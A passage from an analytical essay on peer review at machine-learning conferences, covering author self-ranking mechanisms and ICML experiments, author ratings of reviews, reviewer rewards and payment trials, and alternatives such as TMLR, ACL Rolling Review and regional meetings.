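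Su acknowledges this problem but argues that high scores also bring talks and awards, so the benefit to an author may keep growing as scores rise above the threshold. That is plausible for an author with a chance of an award, but most accepted papers become posters, and many institutions only count acceptances. Area chairs also don't apply a strict threshold, which makes the trick less reliable but doesn't remove the incentive to try it.

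Su also warns that authors could submit weak extra papers and rank them last. A paper at the bottom of the list can raise the scores of those above it if reviewers happen to overrate it, but it can never lower them. Authors would therefore have a reason to add such papers unless the conference screened them out or limited submissions.

*Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) proposes a way to use rankings that works even for authors who care only about how many of their papers are accepted. In the simplest version, the conference reviews an author's top-ranked paper first and considers the next one only if it accepts the first. If one paper has an 80% chance of acceptance and another has 40%, the honest order yields 1.12 acceptances on average (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4), while the reverse order yields 0.72.

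In simulations with ICLR data, this approach saved about 20% of reviews without lowering the quality of the accepted papers. It also gives authors a reason to write fewer, better papers. But one unlucky decision could rule out every paper lower on the list, a serious drawback when decisions are so inconsistent. A rival who marked down the top paper would also harm all the others. The researchers suggest gentler rules, such as giving the next paper a chance of review that depends on the previous paper's score.

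### What if co-authors disagree?

Most papers have several authors, who may submit different rankings. A conference could apply the mechanism to each person's ranking and average the results, but Guo, Su and colleagues (2023) show in *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* that this can reward lying. In one version of their example, a paper that deserves an 8 has five authors, one of whom also has a solo paper that deserves a 4. If she ranks the solo paper first, the mechanism gives both papers a 6 based on her ranking. Nobody else ranks the solo paper, so its final score is 6. The joint paper falls only to 7.6, because the other four authors' rankings leave it at 8.

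Their solution is to divide the papers into blocks and use someone's ranking of a block only if they are an author of every paper in it. Under Su's conditions, each author then does best by ranking honestly if the others do too. But the conference has to ignore all comparisons between papers in different blocks. With ICLR 2023's author lists, the method would have used rankings from only 36% of the authors who had at least two papers.

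Honest disagreement between co-authors can still give one of them a reason to misreport. In another example, two people have written the same three papers, and one mistakenly believes the weakest is the best. The other knows the correct order but does better by swapping the second and third papers in the ranking. The guarantee of honesty therefore depends on co-authors agreeing about their work.

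### What did the ICML experiments find?

ICML began collecting authors' rankings of their own papers in 2023, and Su, Zhang and colleagues analysed the results in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024). The organisers asked for the rankings immediately after the submission deadline and told authors that the rankings wouldn't affect decisions. About 30% of authors with at least two papers ranked them (1,342 of 4,505). Their rankings covered 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. Authors ranked 2,184 papers in 2024 and 3,171 in 2025.

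The rankings were only moderately informative. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors had ranked highest and 26% of those they had ranked lowest. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper initially scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one.

To test whether rankings made scores more accurate, the researchers picked one reviewer's score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The mean squared error fell by 23%, from 2.57 to 1.97, when they averaged the results across co-authors, and by 19% with separate blocks. Guo and colleagues ran a different test on the 2023 data, starting from the score of each paper's least confident reviewer, and the error fell by only 9%.

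Both tests adjusted a single review. Conferences average three or four, which already removes some of the noise, so rankings would probably help less in practice. The tests also measure agreement with other reviewers, who may share a mistaken opinion.

Citations provide a separate check on authors' rankings. Su and Su report in the blog post *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that authors' highest-ranked papers received twice as many citations over 16 months as their lowest-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked highest by their authors. Authors may promote their favourite papers more, but the pattern also held among rejected papers.

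The larger uncertainty is whether authors would rank their papers honestly if the rankings affected decisions. Only 59.4% of the authors surveyed in 2023 said they would likely give the same ranking if ICML used it for decisions. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss several reasons authors might distort their rankings, such as favouring a paper on which they are first author or helping a student who is about to graduate. Authors could also learn from one conference to the next which rankings most improve their papers' chances of acceptance.

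The mechanism also helps authors with many papers more than those with few. It cut the error from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each, but only from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers. Splitting long lists by topic narrowed this gap and still reduced the overall error by about 21%. Authors with one paper have nothing to rank, although 77% of ICML 2023 papers had at least one author with several submissions.

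### How did ICML use rankings in 2026?

ICML 2026 used rankings only to direct area chairs' attention. After the first reviews came in, software calculated the adjusted scores and sorted papers into a few categories by how far they were from the original scores. Area chairs saw each paper's category and could then recruit another reviewer or examine the reviews. Taking part was optional.

Area chairs didn't see whether the adjusted score was higher or lower. In the example with scores of 5, 7 and 4, the first two papers would each have a one-point gap, so their area chairs would get the same signal, even though the author thinks one score is too low and the other too high. An author who exaggerates one paper's merits therefore risks drawing extra scrutiny to another.

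ICML averaged the results across co-authors because this had reduced errors most in the earlier experiments, but doing so gave up the guarantee of honesty that separate blocks provide. This seems reasonable when a false ranking usually causes, at worst, some unnecessary checking, but it would be a poor choice if the adjusted scores decided acceptance.

A collusion ring could do much more damage in that case. Suppose an author in the ring has two papers that score 5.5 and a third that allies have pushed up to 8. If the author ranks the inflated paper last, all three get about 6.3, above a threshold of 6, even though the allies only had to review one of them. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this case, because the author knows in advance which paper reviewers will overrate.

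Under ICML's actual policy, a ring member would instead rank the inflated paper first, so that its high score matches the ranking and attracts no attention. The policy protects better against sabotage, because a hostile review of an author's favourite paper is likely to create a large gap between its score and its rank. In either case, the area chair still has to act on any mismatch.

Su and colleagues said they would report later in 2026 on a randomised experiment at ICML that tests how the length of a ranking affects the results. They don't appear to have published it yet.

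### Letting authors rate their reviews

Authors could also help by judging the reviews they receive, but a study at NeurIPS 2022 found that they tend to prefer reviews that recommend acceptance. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes releasing each review in two parts to discourage authors from punishing harsh reviewers.

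Authors would first see the review's summary, strengths and questions. They would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after submitting this rating, which they couldn't then change. Area chairs would see the rating for that review and the reviewer's average across all the papers they reviewed, which would limit the influence of one vindictive author.

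Authors would also receive a clearly labelled LLM review, to help them spot reviewers who had copied from a chatbot. Reviewers would know that authors were getting this review, but not which model the conference had used.

The delay should reduce retaliation, but authors can often guess a reviewer's opinion from a short or lukewarm list of strengths. Reviewers who want good ratings would have a reason to praise papers they intend to reject. Kim, Lee and Lee suggest limiting the length of the first part, which would also curb padding, since longer reviews tend to get higher ratings.

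An indifferent reviewer could do well under this system. Authors rate the part of a review that an LLM can most easily write, and authors at AAAI rated openly labelled AI reviews highly on several criteria. A reviewer could keep their review from resembling the conference's LLM review by using another model or rewriting the text.

Colluders could also give one another top ratings. If a reviewer has five papers and honest authors give an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, a friend's 5 on one of them raises the average to 3.8. Area chairs' ratings are harder to exploit this way, but they take time from people who already oversee a dozen or more papers each.

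### Badges, impact scores and free registration

Kim, Lee and Lee would use the ratings to award digital badges to the top 10% and top 30% of reviewers, who could display them on their academic profiles. Conferences could also consider the badges when choosing area chairs. These career benefits would also give reviewers more reason to cheat. A ring that traded good ratings might get some of its members appointed to oversee other people's papers.

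Another proposal is a reviewer impact score, based on how influential the papers someone has reviewed later become. This could reward reviewers for getting promising papers rather than for judging them well. A reviewer could raise their score by bidding on papers from famous laboratories, which they may recognise from public preprints, even if their reviews were careless.

Conferences already offer simpler rewards. In 2024, ten of 14 major AI conferences named their outstanding reviewers online, but only four gave them anything of material value, usually free registration. ICML 2024 had planned to reward its top 10% of reviewers but rewarded fewer because it lacked the money.

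ICML 2026 was more generous and promised free registration to the top 25% of its 17,886 reviewers, or nearly 4,500 people, Agarwal and colleagues write. If all of them would otherwise have paid to attend, ICML would have given up about $450,000 for every $100 of the registration fee. The offer probably motivates reviewers who expect to be near the cutoff, but it does little for those who don't plan to attend or whose employer pays the fee. ICML made the offer to everyone, so there is no comparison group to show whether reviews improved.

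### Does paying reviewers work?

The best controlled evidence comes from a medical journal, *Critical Care Medicine*. For *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues sent reviewers 715 invitations between September 2023 and March 2024, alternating every two weeks between offering $250 and offering no payment.

| Outcome | $250 offer | No payment |
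|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 414 | 301 |
| Invitations accepted | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Invitations that led to a completed review | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| Median time to complete a review | 11 days | 12 days |
| Median quality rating by editors, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in completed reviews was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The journal paid for 206 reviews but gained only about 31 more than it would have without payment, so each additional review cost roughly $1,600. Editors' ratings, which covered only 62% of the reviews, show no sign that payment made reviewers more careful. Cotton and colleagues' summary of the trial, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, also mentions an earlier experiment at an economics journal, where a $100 gift card shortened the median review time by eight days.

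The *Critical Care Medicine* trial paid for any completed review, so it didn't test tying payment to quality. The journal *Biology Open* has tried this, paying freelance reviewers £220 per manuscript for a review within four working days, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025). The handling editor rated each review 0, 50 or 100, and a 0 meant no payment and no further invitations.

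Reviewing became much faster. *Fast & Fair peer review*, a report on the pilot, gives an average of 4.6 working days for 20 manuscripts. After the journal expanded the scheme, the average was just over five working days, down from more than seven weeks, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. But the pilot covered manuscripts handled by two editors instead of a random selection, and the journal had signed up its reviewers in advance, which may explain part of the gain. Every review in the pilot was rated 100, so the ratings can't show whether the threat of losing the money improved reviewers' work.

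Speed and completion matter less at AI conferences, which already set short deadlines and require many authors to review. Paying $250 for each of the 90,822 main-track reviews at ICML 2026 would have cost $22.7 million, or about $950 per submission. An indifferent reviewer could have an LLM write the review and still collect the money unless someone checked it closely, and a ring member would be paid for the same inflated review as before.

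## Should conferences stop rationing acceptance?

Conferences could accept every paper that is correct and clear. This would remove some of the incentives to game review, but it wouldn't end the shortage of reviewers. Venues that have moved this way still ration something, such as places at a conference, special awards or reviewing itself.

### Is scarcity the root of the problem?

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) concluded from ICLR data that acceptance rates at the main conferences were "just too low". Previously rejected papers received relatively high scores, which suggested that conferences were turning away good work. The paper argued that when there are more good papers than places, decisions inevitably become subjective and favour certain topics, institutions and authors.

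If conferences accepted every sound paper, a paper's acceptance would no longer depend on the other submissions. Reviewers couldn't free a place by marking down a rival, and filler papers wouldn't create more places. Authors would also have fewer rejected papers to resubmit. If conferences accepted half of all submissions instead of a quarter, and authors still resubmitted 80% of rejected papers, the number of papers under review for each new paper would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7.

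That saving would disappear if authors wrote 50% more papers, and they would have a reason to write more. In the earlier example of slicing, one substantial paper yielded 0.4 acceptances on average, and four thin ones yielded 0.6. If every correct paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, however thin it was, the substantial paper would yield 0.7 and the four thin ones 2.8. Each acceptance would presumably be worth less, but authors would still benefit from slicing wherever institutions simply count papers.

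Judging only correctness wouldn't remove the noise either. Reviewers often miss errors, and an ally could still approve a flawed paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention *PLOS ONE*, a journal that doesn't judge importance, as a possible model for NeurIPS. But their 2021 experiment suggested that raising the acceptance rate alone might do little to make decisions less arbitrary.

### What is selection for?

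The ICLR 2027 chairs say the main purpose of review is to separate signal from noise, because machine learning produces far more research than anyone can read. Review should also improve papers, show non-experts which findings are credible, and help institutions allocate jobs and money.

Only the first and last of these purposes clearly require selection. Reviewers can improve a paper or vouch for its evidence without limiting how many others get in. The chairs admit that checking correctness can take a huge amount of work, so reviewers might not save much time if they stopped judging importance.

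Readers would notice a higher acceptance rate, though. If ICLR 2027 accepted half of its 40,458 reviewed papers, it would have about 20,000 in its programme, compared with 11,500 at the previous year's acceptance rate.

The present filter carries some information about quality. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027, the typical accepted paper ranked above 75% of submissions in quality, and the typical rejected paper above 38%. The simulation defines quality as whatever a paper's reviewers would agree on, which could be wrong. But 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half. A filter like this helps someone deciding which of thousands of papers to read, but it's a poor basis for judging a job applicant with one or two publications.

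Adding reviews would take a lot of work for a small gain in accuracy. Raising the number of reviews per paper to the 2026 level would have taken about 50 more working years and increased the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

In *Change the Funnel*, Arbuzov and colleagues propose a way to select papers with less reviewing work. An AI check would first return a fifth of submissions as unready. Submitters would then rank short summaries of other people's remaining papers, ten at a time, until 20 people had ranked each paper. Only the 300 highest-ranked of every 1,000 submissions would get full reviews.

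In their simulation, this took 3.4 hours of expert time per submission instead of 6. It also accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, up from 74%. However, they assume that a summary reveals as much about a paper as a full reading does, and have no measurements to support this for machine-learning papers. The process would also leave about 70% of papers without a written review, which would undermine the chairs' aim of improving the work.

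### A journal that doesn't judge importance

TMLR comes closest to accepting every sound paper. Its editors ask whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest. Authors may resubmit a rejected paper, but they must link to the old version and describe their changes.

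Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, give these figures for the journal's second and third years:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions a month | About 100 | About 150 |
| Acceptance rate, excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
| Acceptance rate, including them | 50% | 51% |
| Median days to a decision, short papers | 91 | 97 |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
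| Action editors (similar to area chairs) | 202 | 418 |

TMLR doesn't limit how many papers it accepts, yet its acceptance rate barely changed while submissions grew by about half. A flat rate is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate target than Shan and colleagues suggest, though two years is a short record.

TMLR has had a heavy workload even though it doesn't ration acceptance. It has recently been receiving about 790 papers a month, and its editors often complained that they couldn't find responsive reviewers. Besides setting author quotas, TMLR closed to new submissions for about five weeks in each of the last two winters.

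TMLR also gives some papers a higher status through certifications. Featured is for work that would probably earn a talk or spotlight at a top conference, and Outstanding is equivalent to a best-paper award. A third, J2C (journal-to-conference), depends on whether the editor and reviewers think the paper would suit a conference.

Any of the three makes a paper eligible for presentation at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray write in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* that nobody reviews the paper again, and that each 2026 conference had room for up to 150 journal papers. NeurIPS 2026 announced only 88, so it doesn't seem to have run out of places. In an earlier pilot, 75 TMLR papers qualified for ICLR 2025. TMLR published about 900 papers in 2024.

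The certifications give people something new to game, because they depend partly on taste. Authors can recommend an editor to handle their paper, and outsiders can volunteer to review it if the editor agrees. A group of friends could use either rule to help each other earn certifications, although there don't appear to be any public reports of such abuse.

### Reviewing first and choosing a conference later

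ACL Rolling Review (ARR) still has conferences select papers but tries to avoid reviewing the same paper repeatedly. Under the original plan from ACL (2020), authors submit to a shared pool and receive reviews and an editor's summary. They can then revise the paper or offer it to a conference, whose program chairs choose from the reviewed papers. If one conference rejects the paper, the authors can offer it to another with the same reviews.

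The plan was for 2,000 to 4,000 reviewers. By May 2026, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) had more than 10,000 and still couldn't keep up, partly because authors kept timing their submissions for particular conferences. ARR asked authors to submit in quieter cycles, since they can take their reviews to any participating conference.

An ACL committee had earlier considered having only as many review cycles as conferences, which would have ended the separation. Its members couldn't even agree on what the problem was. ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) records the eventual compromise, which cut review cycles from six a year to five.

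ACL also approved a trial in which ARR itself would decide which papers to accept for Findings, according to Feng's *ARR Policy Update*. Findings is ACL's publication for sound papers that don't get into the main conference. It lets ACL publish more papers while keeping the main programme selective.

Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review (2026) has limited the number of papers it reviews to what its reviewers can handle. Authors must also supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each submission. These rules protect reviewers, but they ration access before anyone has judged the papers. Newcomers are likely to struggle most with the reviewer requirement, and 38% of submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record.

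### Would more space help?

Conferences usually guarantee that accepted papers can be presented in person. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that the size of the venue therefore limits how many papers a conference accepts. Agarwal and colleagues loosened this limit at ICML 2026 by making attendance optional, but the acceptance rate hardly changed.

Optional attendance helps people who can't travel. An Bo, the program chair for IJCAI 2027, told 雷峰网 that visa refusals had kept many Chinese researchers away from the 2026 meeting in Germany.

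NeurIPS has tried using several sites, and its 2025 plans included meetings in Mexico City and Copenhagen, according to Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*. They object that extra sites leave all the reviewing in the same annual rush, and that one site may become more prestigious than the others. More room alone evidently doesn't make a conference less selective, since the NeurIPS chairs had space to spare in 2025 and still accepted about the usual share of submissions.

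Chen and colleagues would instead split a conference into three parts:

- Academic societies would run a shared reviewing system that accepts submissions all year.
- Authors of accepted papers would present them at a regional meeting of their choice.
- Live-streamed talks, online posters and discussion channels would connect the meetings.

The main benefit would be less travel. Chen and colleagues estimate that return flights for the 3,836 first authors at NeurIPS 2024 would have produced 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 2.2 tonnes each. They expect more than 90% of attendees at a regional meeting to come from the same region, but that figure is a design goal rather than a trial result.

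They put the size of the meetings at 500 to 1,500 people in one passage and 50 to 200 in another. NeurIPS 2024 had 13,307 attendees, so replacing it would take between 9 and 27 of the larger meetings, or at least 67 of the smaller ones. Some meetings would probably become more prestigious than others, a problem Chen and colleagues also see in multi-site conferences.

The proposal also keeps accept-or-reject decisions, so it would do more to reduce crowding at conference venues than to shorten review queues. TMLR and ARR already accept papers throughout much of the year, and both are overloaded.

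### What would employers count instead?

If only one conference stopped being selective, it would risk its reputation. Shan and colleagues consider a stable acceptance rate crucial to a conference's prestige. ACL's 2020 plan notes that some organisations judge conferences by their acceptance rate, which can affect researchers' careers.

ACL worried that ARR would make its conferences look too easy to get into, because authors with bad reviews might not apply. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 reviewed papers, authors apply to a conference with 4,000 of them, and it accepts 1,000. The conference has accepted 25% of applications but only 10% of the pool. ACL considered both measures, as well as one based on how an accepted paper's score compares with the rest of the pool.

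The acceptance rate is a poor guide to quality. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it can rise, fall or stay the same when a conference raises its standard. For example, a conference that accepts 5,000 of 20,000 papers might raise its standard so that only 4,000 qualify. If researchers then hold back 8,000 weaker papers, the acceptance rate rises from 25% to 33%.

If conferences accepted nearly every sound paper, hiring committees could read candidates' best papers themselves, but many would probably look for another shortcut, such as talks, awards or certifications. The disagreement over talks and spotlights at NeurIPS 2021 suggests that these may be even less reliable than acceptances are now. In *Change the Funnel*'s simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% had only a 37% chance of getting a talk or spotlight.

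Citation counts don't depend on a single committee, but they take years to build up, so they are of little use for judging a recent PhD graduate. Researchers could also arrange to cite one another, as some already arrange to review one another.

There is little public evidence that employers or ranking bodies have stopped relying on where a paper appeared. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, keeps a list of approved venues that includes conferences and journals. Cho and colleagues report that some institutions would count TMLR papers only if databases such as Scopus listed the journal. Scopus approved TMLR in January 2025, so its papers can now count at more institutions, but those institutions would still be judging papers by where they appeared.

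China has the closest thing to a test of whether rankings affect submissions. The China Computer Federation, whose list universities there use in promotions and performance reviews, recently moved IJCAI from A to B. 雷峰网 reports that Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026, over 60% of the total, and concludes that people may have overestimated the list's influence.

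The figures don't establish this, because the article doesn't give the previous year's number of Chinese submissions or say whether authors knew about the downgrade before the deadline. It also suggests that the downgrade deterred people who only wanted an A-ranked publication, which would mean the list does influence where they submit.
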